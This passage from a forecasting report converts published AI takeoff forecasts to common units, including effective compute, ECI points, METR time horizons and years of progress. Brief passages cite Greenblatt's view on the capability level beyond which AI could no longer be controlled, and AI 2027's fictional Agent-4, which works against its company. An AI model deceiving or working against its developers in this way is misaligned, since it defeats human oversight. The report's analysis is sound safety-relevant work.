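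This isn't directly comparable with Forethought's 60%, which is the chance of a given amount of progress in a year. An explosion in Tadepalli's sense could take much longer than a year to begin, and a large initial speed-up could bring three years of progress in one year without an explosion. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the need for compute for training and experiments, which could slow research even if both returns were above 1.

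### How fast algorithms have improved

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3x to 60x a year. The 3x estimate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues also use 3x but mention a 2025 estimate of about 6x.

More direct measurements haven't narrowed the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one's ability with less training compute. The pairs implied that the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, but the researchers called the method quite unreliable because they had so few data points. They also warned that careless use could produce a factor of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million. A fivefold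 difference over one month, compounded over a year, gives this rate (author's arithmetic).

The next table converts a forecast of 6 OOMs of software progress into years of progress at different rates. It assumes that training compute has been growing fivefold each year (author's arithmetic).

| Algorithmic gain per year | 6 OOMs in years of software progress | Software's share of all progress | 6 OOMs in years of overall progress | Speed-up needed for three years in one |
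|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12.6 | 41% | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 6 times | 7.7 | 53% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 60 times | 3.4 | 72% | 2.4 | 4.2 |

A higher estimate of how fast algorithms have been improving makes a forecast of 6 OOMs less dramatic, because people would have made that progress in a few years anyway. It makes a forecast of three years of progress more dramatic, because three years then amounts to more OOMs, rising from 3.5 at the lowest rate to 7.4 at the highest (author's arithmetic).

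Years of overall progress vary less than years of software progress because part of overall progress comes from compute, whose growth is known fairly well. Overall years are therefore the safer unit for comparing forecasts. But the rate of progress also affects whether a takeoff happens at all. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by the rate of efficiency progress, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning everything else in the model.

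### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates express an algorithmic gain as a single number, which assumes that a method that saves two-thirds of the computation for a small model would also save two-thirds for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with Ho and colleagues' estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year (author's arithmetic).

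Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without various innovations and measured how much computation each one saved. Most saved less than half, and together they made the models less than ten times more efficient. The gains overlapped, so a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times more efficient than the old design, although multiplying the separate results predicted 21.7 times. The researchers thought that innovations they hadn't tested might add another factor of less than ten. The total efficiency gain for small models would then be less than 100 times, or about 1.5 times a year at most (author's arithmetic).

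Most of the missing progress appears to come from two changes that help large models more than small ones. The first was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. At the scale of 2017 models, the estimated gain was about 77 times. The second was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The two changes together account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

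Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. If a company trains larger Transformers every year without improving the algorithm, their advantage over an LSTM of the same size keeps growing, and so does the measured gain in efficiency.

A takeoff on a fixed supply of chips wouldn't get the software progress that comes from growing compute budgets. Forethought allows for this when estimating r, but not in the recent rate of software progress, which it multiplies by the initial speed-up. If some of that recent progress came from growing budgets, software progress would slow once compute stopped growing, and a speed-up of 8 would multiply a lower rate.

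There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. First, the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards, so the results for large models are extrapolations. Second, a takeoff would begin at a very large scale, where an invention like the Transformer helps most. Automated researchers could look for new methods that work especially well at that scale, even if the old ones yielded no further gains.

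### What another factor of ten buys

Forecasts measured in effective compute leave open how capable the resulting AI would be. Greenblatt's essay is the main attempt to estimate this for AI that already matches top human researchers. His median forecast for the first year after full automation is 6 OOMs, all from software. He equates this to about five years of progress, at 1.2 OOMs per year. At Forethought's rate of one OOM per year, it would be six years.

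Greenblatt guesses that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute could simultaneously let an AI company run 3 times as many copies, make each copy 1.25 times faster, and improve each copy's rank among human professionals by a factor of 20. A tenfold improvement in rank is the difference between the 1,000th best software engineer in the world and the 100th best. For an AI that is already the best, the same improvement is like being the best across ten Earths.

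Greenblatt starts with 20,000 AI copies working at 50 times human speed, equivalent to a million researchers, each roughly as good as the tenth best AI researcher in the world. After 6 OOMs, there would be 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers, each far better than any person. Greenblatt rounds up to reach 4 billion. Multiplying his factors exactly gives about 2.8 billion (this report's arithmetic).

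Greenblatt thinks rank works well near the top of the human range but understates progress beyond it. He guesses that the best Go AI people could now build is 3 to 8 OOMs beyond the first AI to beat the best human. That AI would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and perhaps no number of Earths would produce a human player as good. He therefore prefers to measure quality in standard deviations and estimates that each OOM adds about 1.2. At that rate, six OOMs would take AI from slightly below the best human researcher to more than 6 standard deviations above.

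The two scales agree surprisingly well on the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR). Greenblatt puts a company's best researchers about 3 standard deviations above its median employee, so a SIAR would be 6 standard deviations above the best. An AI that starts 0.5 standard deviations below the best would need about 5.4 OOMs to reach that level. Tom Davidson's version of the SIAR ranks a million times beyond the top expert, and an AI that starts as the tenth best would also need about 5.4 OOMs to reach it (author's arithmetic).

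The evidence for 1.2 is thin. GPT-4 used perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5 and scored 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations higher on exams such as the SAT, LSAT and AP Calculus. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on programming contests and competition mathematics. OpenAI has said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt guesses the step from o1-preview to o1 was similar.

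A reader objected that these figures for the reasoning models cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the earlier training on text. If o3 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for its earlier training, and o1 used a tenth of that amount for reinforcement learning, total compute would have risen only about 1.8 times from o1 to o3, and each OOM would have been worth nearly 4 standard deviations (author's arithmetic). Greenblatt replied that the underestimate was probably mild, because reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement on these tasks.

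Other comparisons also point to larger gains. The relationship between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per OOM, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt gives these little weight, but they raise his estimate somewhat. Asked about the essay, he said the gain might reach 1.3 or 1.4 if a company focused only on quality and ignored speed and cost. He also said his estimates for today's AI would probably be substantially lower, so his figures are a poor guide to the next model.

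Even small errors in this conversion could matter for safety. Greenblatt thinks AI systems 6 standard deviations beyond the human range, in such numbers and at such speeds, would probably be impossible to control with fairly ordinary methods. At 4 standard deviations, control might just be possible with strict limits on speed and numbers and a lot of human checking. These two levels are about 1.7 OOMs apart if each OOM adds 1.2 standard deviations, but only half an OOM apart if each adds 4 (author's arithmetic).

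### After a change of method

Effective compute works best as a unit when new methods use less compute to do the same thing as old ones, and works badly when they do something the old ones could hardly do at all. This is part of why Forethought disagrees with Kokotajlo and Lifland about r.

The gain from an OOM of compute depends on how the compute is used. Developers can improve reasoning models with more reinforcement learning or more computation per answer. One analysis found that ten times more reinforcement learning helped about as much as three times more computation per answer, and that matching a hundredfold increase in computation per answer took 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. An OOM of reinforcement learning is therefore worth only about half an OOM of computation per answer, and neither is necessarily worth the same as an OOM of ordinary training. A company could report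 the same growth in compute two years in a row and get very different gains in ability.

Forethought assumes that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has in recent years. This could be too optimistic if companies have to use a lot of compute to generate good training data, which they didn't need to do in the past. It could be too pessimistic if someone finds a design that improves faster with scale. Forethought also says that a radically new approach could bring massive progress without much increase in effective compute. It thinks thirty years of progress in one year is more likely to happen this way than through a gain of 30 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

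Greenblatt suggests a way to extrapolate ability without using effective compute. If AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median researcher to the level of its best few, five more years of progress at the same pace would take it two and a half times that distance beyond the best. If AI progress was already three times faster than normal over this stretch, a gap that took one calendar year would count as three years of ordinary progress, so five years of ordinary progress would cover only about 1.7 such gaps.

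A change of method matters less here because the forecaster measures the pace in terms of ability from the start. The forecaster still has to assume that AI will move beyond the human range at about the same pace as it moved through it. The main drawback is that the best data will arrive very late, because no one can measure how long AI took to pass through the top of the human range in AI research until it has done so, and the takeoff may already have begun by then.

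## Model generations and the size of one step

Forecasters often describe AI progress in model generations, because readers who have never heard of effective compute may still remember how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-2. But a generation could mean a new name, a tenfold rise in training compute, a new model trained from scratch, or a fixed gain in measured ability. The choice of definition greatly changes the number of generations counted, as this table shows for one real period and one fictional one (author's arithmetic).

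| What counts as a generation | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | *AI 2027*, from SC to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| A new whole number | 1 | 2 |
| Any new version number | 7 | Not given |
| Ten times the training compute | Unknown | 0 |
| A new model trained from scratch | Unknown | 0 or 1 |
| 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.1 | Beyond the range of today's tests |

The real period is the 13 months from August 2025 to September 2026. The fictional period is the nine months of 2027 in which the scenario goes from a superhuman coder (SC) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score, and the best models have recently gained about 15 points a year.

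### The Agent series in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems are named Agent-0 to Agent-5. This table matches Agent-1 through Agent-5 to the milestones, using the ending in which OpenBrain doesn't slow down. The speed-ups for Agent-5 come from Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast.

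| System | First appears | Milestone | Research speed-up | Relation to the system before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | None | 1.5, later 2 | New model |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | None, but close to the best human research engineers | 3 | New model, updated every day |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | SC | 4, rising to 25 by August | Adds a new kind of memory and a new training method |
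| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | About 50 | Starts as a copy of Agent-3 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), then ASI in December | 250, rising to 2,000 | Agent-4's network, largely rewritten as readable code |

The milestones and models do not always match exactly. Kokotajlo and Lifland date the SAR to August 2027, when the scenario's research speed-up reaches the factor of 25 they assign to a SAR. But Agent-4 is still a plan that month, so either an improved Agent-3 or an unfinished Agent-4 must have been the first to reach the milestone.

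The amount of progress covered by each name also varies widely. The speed-up rises only from 3 to 4 when Agent-3 replaces Agent-2, then from 4 to 25 while Agent-3 keeps its name. In the *AI 2027* race ending, Agent-5 starts as a SIAR in November, passes ASI in December and is "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028, all under the same name. Some new names mark no advance. Agent-1-mini and Agent-3-mini are cheaper versions of existing systems, and Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3.

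Even the point where one system ends is hard to determine. OpenBrain builds Agent-2 to never really finish training. Every day it updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using data that the previous day's version produced. By the time Agent-3 appears, about 60 versions have shared the name Agent-2 (author's arithmetic). Two teams that tested "Agent-2" six weeks apart would be testing different systems and might reasonably get different results.

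Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues say in a footnote that they expect OpenBrain to release models more often than the story shows, and that they left out the smaller releases for brevity. The number of Agents in the story is therefore lower than the number of models they expect the company to release.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a new generation of intelligence". In OpenAI's numbering, Astra is one step beyond GPT-5. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI, and Epoch AI put Astra at 167 in September 2026, so this step was 17 points. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger and much slower, at about 24 points over 29 months (author's arithmetic), based on GPT-4's score of 125.7 in an earlier edition of the index.

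Many models came out between GPT-5 and Astra. A table from Epoch AI that runs to June 2026 shows ten that beat every earlier score. The author calculated the last column.

| Model | Release | ECI | Gain over the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.0 |
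| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 2.7 |

Eight of the ten are OpenAI's. Astra brings the total to at least 11. Claude Fable 5 trails GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.3 points, so a small revision could put it ahead. If that happened and another company's model set a record over the summer, the total would reach 13, nine of them OpenAI's.

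The total also depends on how we count models released on the same day. If we count only the best model from each date, the ten records become six. OpenAI's Pro versions appear to be its ordinary models with more computation per answer. Leaving them out gives eight records up to June, only four of them OpenAI's (author's arithmetic).

Progress between point releases is no more regular than progress between whole-numbered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points higher than Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 added only 0.8, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5 (author's arithmetic). An increase of 0.1 in a version number could therefore mean anything from no progress to almost half a year of progress at the recent pace.

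The last step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, was not especially large either. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra also took about half as long per task. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that the two models performed similarly on the general index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. After updating that index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra 53 points, six more than GPT-5.6 Sol and the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who hears that GPT-6 was "a generation ahead" needs to know whether it is being compared with GPT-5 or with the model OpenAI was selling the month before.

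One could instead start a new generation whenever another model takes the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and a typical model held it for about seven weeks. This definition describes competition between companies well, but a model can take the lead by a fraction of a point.

### Training compute and new models

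A tenfold rise in training compute defines a model generation more precisely than a new name does, at least when companies publish the figures. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) uses a similar definition for OpenAI's reasoning models. It estimates that companies had enough compute to scale up reinforcement learning by another factor of 30 after o3, which would be "enough for o4.5" at a factor of ten per generation.

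A tenfold rise in total training compute takes about 18 months if compute grows 4.5 times a year, the rate Redwood Research takes from Epoch AI, and about 22 months at the 3.5 times a year that Redwood Research expected in future (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI's June table has no compute estimate for any of OpenAI's numbered models after GPT-5, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether Astra is a new generation in this sense.

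The definition also puts some models in a strange order. GPT-4.5 had one of the largest training runs when it came out in February 2025. GPT-5 followed five months later and scored about 13.5 points higher on the ECI (author's arithmetic), yet Epoch AI concluded that it had probably used less training compute. By compute alone, GPT-5 would be the earlier model. According to Redwood Research, the likely reason is that reinforcement learning was giving better returns than more training on text.

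Comparisons between companies are even stranger. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 86 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released six months later, but Kimi K2.5 scored 1.3 points higher (author's arithmetic). The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly available models like Kimi K2.5 train more heavily for the tests. But even if the compute estimate were off by a factor of several, the difference in compute would still be large.

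This definition fails more completely for takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed, so their forecast contains no new generations between SC and ASI, however capable the systems become. In the scenario itself, compute keeps growing at its usual rate of 4.5 times a year, but that gives only a threefold increase in nine months (author's arithmetic).

Counting only models trained from scratch also fails, because it misses large gains from further training. In AI 2027, OpenBrain no longer starts giant training runs by the middle of 2027 because it can do better by continuing to train its existing system. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3, so it wouldn't count. Agent-5 might count because its design is very different, although OpenBrain makes it by rewriting Agent-4's network. Real companies also make large gains without new base models. Redwood Research thinks that o3 was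 probably built on GPT-4.1, which wasn't much better than o1's base model, and that most of o3's improvement came from reinforcement learning.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A fixed gain in ability avoids these problems if we can measure ability on one scale over several years. Individual tests can't do this, because most last only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 tests of different difficulty. Models from different years have taken overlapping sets of tests, so Epoch AI can estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. It assumes that a model's expected score on a test is

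1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

An expected score can be expressed as a ratio by dividing it by what is missing from 100%, so 80% gives 4 and 50% gives 1. Under the formula, a gain of ten points multiplies this ratio by the same amount on any one test, whether the model started at 100 or 140. In theory, then, ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

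Equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in capability. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that numbers measure something only if the relations between them match relations we can observe. We can observe that one model beats another on most tests, which justifies ranking them. The distances between scores are harder to justify because models have different strengths. For example, a single score can't fully describe a model that does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160 but worse on everything else, and so scores 155 overall.

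Old scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index with new models and tests. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 points in one edition and 147 in a later one, although the model hadn't changed. GPT-5 stayed at 150 by definition, so the gap between the two models halved (author's arithmetic). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Epoch AI had just added seven more tests to the index, which may have changed the scores again.

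So the ECI is good enough to measure steps of ten points or more between models released since 2023, but not small ones. The ten records above beat their predecessors by 1.1 points on average, while Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for each is between 9 and 12 points wide (author's arithmetic). Their order is probably less uncertain than these intervals imply, since the models were scored on many of the same tests and their scores would share some errors. A revision like the one to o3 could still easily reorder several of them, but it would not erase the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra.

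Points can also be converted to calendar time if the forecaster states which period's rate of progress they used. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards, and a later estimate was 14 a year since September 2024. The step from GPT-5 to Astra was slightly more than a year of progress at 14 to 15 points a year, or more than two years at the older rate (author's arithmetic).

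The scale gets less reliable towards the top. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A far better successor would score about the same on tests like these. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro already extends 9 points above its score but only 3 below, presumably because few of the tests are hard enough to show its limits.

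A point also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of anything else. Ten more points might double an AI's usefulness to researchers at one level and multiply it by ten at another. Epoch AI gives the same warning in general terms, and cautions elsewhere that there is "no single, objective measure" of long-term progress. To compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Epoch AI used tests that people cared about at the time of each step. That is a fair way to judge whether both steps felt large, but it doesn't show that they were the same size.

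### METR's time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon has a more concrete unit. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people take to do them. It then fits a curve to show how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI spends on it.

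A simple version of the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and k is how steeply success falls. If h is four hours and k is 1, the AI completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks (author's arithmetic, with invented figures).

Each doubling of the horizon is a natural step. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, METR had found a doubling every seven months since 2019 and every four months since 2024. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that one doubling corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points. At that rate, 15 points a year is one doubling every four months (author's arithmetic), so the two measures agree fairly well.

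METR's time horizon and the ECI can still rank particular models differently. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon was 3.6 hours for GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which should put Opus 4.5 about 3 points ahead on the ECI (author's arithmetic). But Epoch AI scores Opus 4.5 slightly below GPT-5, probably because METR's tasks are mostly software, while the ECI covers a wider range of skills.

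The bigger problem for takeoff forecasts is measuring long horizons. At 5 points per doubling, the 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra would be 3.4 doublings and would raise the horizon from 3.6 hours to about 38, well past METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements (author's arithmetic). Once an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For an AI that completes 75% of 16-hour tasks, the horizon would be 48 hours if k is 1 and 144 hours if k is 0.5 (author's arithmetic, with invented figures).

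Longer tasks would only postpone this problem. An AI that succeeds more than half the time at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, because its curve never falls to 50%. *AI 2027* comes close to forecasting this. One of its methods for forecasting when SC will arrive starts with a horizon of 30 minutes and a doubling time of four months, with each doubling 15% easier than the last. That method uses a success rate of 80% rather than 50%, but the same argument applies. If "15% easier" means 15% quicker, the horizon would reach one working year, or about 2,000 hours, after 23 months, and infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next four months (author's arithmetic).

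The scenario's SC arrives in March 2027 with a horizon of a little over a year. On these assumptions, its horizon would become infinite by July, before the scenario reaches a SAR. SAR, SIAR and ASI would then all have infinite horizons, so this measure could not distinguish them, though Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that going from SAR to ASI would take more than a hundred years of unaided human research.

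### Which definition to use

Training compute is the right measure for planning data centres or for separating hardware's contribution to progress from software's. Using it requires a compute figure for each model, because a model's name and test scores don't reliably indicate how much compute went into training it.

Knowing whether a company trained a model from scratch helps in tracing a fault to its source. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and so inherits goals that OpenBrain didn't intend. But testers would be wrong to treat the two as one generation. Agent-3 is dishonest but not hostile, and further training makes Agent-4 deliberately work against the company, so good results from tests of Agent-3 wouldn't show that Agent-4 was safe.

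A fixed gain in measured ability is the best unit for comparing how fast AI improves in different periods. A step of 15 ECI points is convenient because it corresponds to about a year of recent progress and is large enough that most revisions of the index would not erase it. Doublings of METR's time horizon are easier to picture and work about as well while the horizon is below 16 hours. Neither scale works for AI far beyond today's systems, so forecasters have to rely on estimates such as years of progress or the research speed-up.

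Names suit none of these purposes unless someone also gives the size of the step. "Two generations" could mean two of OpenAI's whole-number versions, a gain of 41 points from GPT-4 to Astra, or two successive records, a gain of less than one point (author's arithmetic). The difference matters for learning by trial. If a fault first appears at 165 points, a developer who last tested a system at 150 will encounter it after a year's worth of untested progress, while a developer who tested every record-setting model will encounter it only a few points above a system whose behaviour is already known.

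## Published forecasts converted to a common scale

*AI 2027* measures its takeoff in months, while Forethought's model measures years of progress. Comparing them requires an estimate of how many years of progress separate *AI 2027*'s milestones, which Tom Davidson gives in a footnote to Forethought's paper. His calculation is short, but it depends on several guesses, and changing some of them changes the answer a lot.

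### Davidson's conversion

Davidson treats the superhuman coder (SC) as roughly equivalent to ASARA, Forethought's term for an AI that can replace every researcher at a company. He thinks an SC is better at coding than ASARA and maybe a bit worse at having ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast for the time from SC to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is eight months, so Davidson uses the same figure for the time from ASARA to SIAR.

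Davidson then measures the distance between ASARA and SIAR by rank. He puts a SIAR a million-fold above the top expert, assuming a leading company's median technical employee is about the 1,000th best in the world. ASARA is only as good as the average employee, whom he puts about 100-fold below the top expert, so a SIAR is about 100 million-fold above ASARA.

Davidson converts rank into effective compute using a guess from Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt that each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute improves an AI's rank 20-fold. A 100-million-fold improvement then takes about 6 OOMs. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so this is about six years of progress at that rate.

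*AI 2027* therefore forecasts six years of progress in eight months, or nine times the recent pace. Its median date for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is five months later. Davidson assumes that this last step equals another four years of progress, for a total of ten years in 13 months. Forethought's model produces at least ten years of progress within one year in 18% of its simulations, so Davidson tentatively concludes that the model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than *AI 2027*'s median.

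The two forecasts are unusually easy to compare because both hold compute fixed. If one had included continued chip purchases, Davidson would also have had to estimate how much of the progress came from hardware.

### Changing the assumptions

If we start from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) instead of SC, *AI 2027* forecasts progress at 14 times the recent pace rather than nine (author's arithmetic). The April 2025 SAR is already as good as the top expert, so only the million-fold improvement remains. That improvement would take about 4.6 years at the recent pace, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates leave four months for it.

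However, the later start hardly affects Davidson's 20%. Going by its median dates, *AI 2027* would have 8.6 years of progress in the roughly nine months from SAR to ASI (author's arithmetic). Forethought's model produces ten years of progress within four months in 12% of simulations and within a year in 18%. Most takeoffs fast enough to match *AI 2027* would therefore still be fast enough if the *AI 2027* takeoff were several months shorter.

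The guess about the median employee's rank matters more, because it affects both the distance from ASARA to the top expert and the distance from the top expert to a SIAR. If the median employee is the 100th best in the world, and ASARA is still ten times better in rank than that person, a SIAR is 3.8 years above ASARA. If the median employee is the 10,000th best, a SIAR is 8.5 years above ASARA (author's arithmetic).

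Greenblatt's exchange rate also includes gains in speed and numbers that a SIAR doesn't need. The April definition of a SIAR requires the same 30-fold speed and numbers as that of an SC, so a company could put nearly all of its gains into quality and reach a SIAR sooner.

A more drastic change is to measure "twice the gap" in standard deviations, as the AI Futures Project has done since December 2025. In a company with 1,000 researchers, a SIAR would then be as rare as one person in 10^20. An ASARA that ranks 100-fold below the company's best researcher is about one in ten, so the SIAR ranks 10^19-fold higher. At a 20-fold improvement in rank per OOM, that is 14.6 OOMs (author's arithmetic).

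This is only a stress test, because it defines the SIAR on one scale and converts it on another. Greenblatt thinks rank makes progress look too slow above the human range. If we use standard deviations for both steps, the SIAR is about 8 standard deviations above ASARA, which is 6.7 OOMs at his rate of 1.2 standard deviations per OOM. Davidson's answer therefore still holds under the new definition, as long as the conversion changes to match. It is more sensitive to the conversion rate. Greenblatt's comparison with the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggested 2 to 4 standard deviations per OOM, and at 4 the distance shrinks to 2 OOMs (author's arithmetic).

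This table shows how each change affects the stretch that ends with a SIAR (author's arithmetic).

| Change to Davidson's calculation | Years of progress | Months in *AI 2027* | Pace compared with recent years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 9 times |
| Start at SAR | 4.6 | 4 | 14 times |
| Median employee is 100th best in the world | 3.8 | 8 | 6 times |
| Median employee is 10,000th best in the world | 8.5 | 8 | 13 times |
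| Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as Greenblatt assumes | 5 | 8 | 7.5 times |
| Standard deviations throughout, 1.2 per OOM | 6.7 | 8 | 10 times |
| Standard deviations throughout, 4 per OOM | 2 | 8 | 3 times |
| Stress test: standard deviations for the SIAR, rank for the conversion | 14.6 | 8 | 22 times |

Davidson gives no reason for putting four years of progress between SIAR and ASI. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates, this step is 1.25 to 1.5 times as large as the step from SAR to SIAR. If the step from SAR to SIAR is 4.6 years of progress, the step to ASI would be six or seven years rather than four, and *AI 2027* would fit 12 or 13 years of progress into 13 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this ratio, 0.3 to 7.5, would give a range of 1.4 to 35 years for the step to ASI (author's arithmetic).

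Forethought's ceiling on software also matters more when the distance is longer. The ceiling rules out ten years of progress in 40% of the simulations and 13 years in 70% (author's arithmetic). If Davidson had used seven years for the last step, his model's probability for *AI 2027* would have been noticeably lower than 20%.

### Ten years or 118

Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimates for the three stages from SC to ASI add up to 118 human-only years. Davidson's estimate is ten years of overall progress. Forethought attributes only half of recent progress to software, so Davidson's estimate would be 20 years of software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's total is still almost six times as large.

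The difference comes mainly from whether companies add researchers and chips. A "year of progress" is based on the rate of the past few years, when companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips for their experiments. In a human-only year, the staff and chips stay the same. Because improvements get harder to find, each year of work by the same staff brings less progress than the one before. This is why the last stage, from SIAR to ASI, takes up 95 of the 118 human-only years but only four of Davidson's ten years of progress.

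Growth in staff might be enough to explain the gap. Forethought cites data on computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. Since efficiency doubled about every nine months, the number of researchers must have doubled about once a year. A company whose staff grew that fast would take six to seven years to do the work that would take its original staff 118 years. It would reach SIAR after about four years and ASI a little over two years later, roughly the same proportions as Davidson's six and four. If doubling the staff makes research only 1.5 times faster, because people working in parallel duplicate some work, the total rises to about ten years (author's arithmetic).

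These six to ten years include only software progress, so they correspond to roughly three to five years of overall progress. This second conversion of *AI 2027* is at most half of Davidson's ten years. It uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate of the remaining research and does not require guessing how an AI company's employees rank in the world. But it assumes that a company's staff grows as fast as the field of computer vision did, and it leaves out the growth in chips for experiments, which would have sped up the research further. There is no strong reason to prefer either conversion.

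### The forecasts side by side

All but one of the other forecasts are easier to convert. Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress is about five years of overall progress at the recent rates given in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He compares it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years.

Aschenbrenner starts from a larger automated workforce than Forethought does. In Situational Awareness, automation replaces a few hundred researchers with the equivalent of perhaps 100 million, which multiplies research labour by more than 100,000. ASARA multiplies it by 900. Supplying the extra labour through better software alone would take almost seven doublings, or nearly another year of progress (author's arithmetic). But Aschenbrenner gets much of it from an enormous number of chips, so we can't simply add a year to his five.

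Erdil and Barnett are much more sceptical. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop a software-only takeoff before it improves efficiency tenfold (one OOM). The takeoff would then produce less than about one year of progress in Forethought's units.

The exception is the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which gives probabilities for how long it will take to get from an automated coder (AC) to ASI, but not the amount of progress between them. Estimating that amount with Davidson's method would require knowing how an AC ranks as a researcher, but the definition of AC covers only coding.

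| Forecast | Start | End | Published unit | Main conditions | Calendar length | Years of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | SC | SIAR, then ASI | Calendar time | Fixed training compute; SC in March 2027 | Medians of 8 and 13 months | 6 and 10 by Davidson's conversion; 3 to 5 for the whole stretch by human-only years |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's settings | AC | ASI | Calendar time | Compute keeps growing | 26% chance of less than 1 year, 43% of less than 3 | Cannot be converted |
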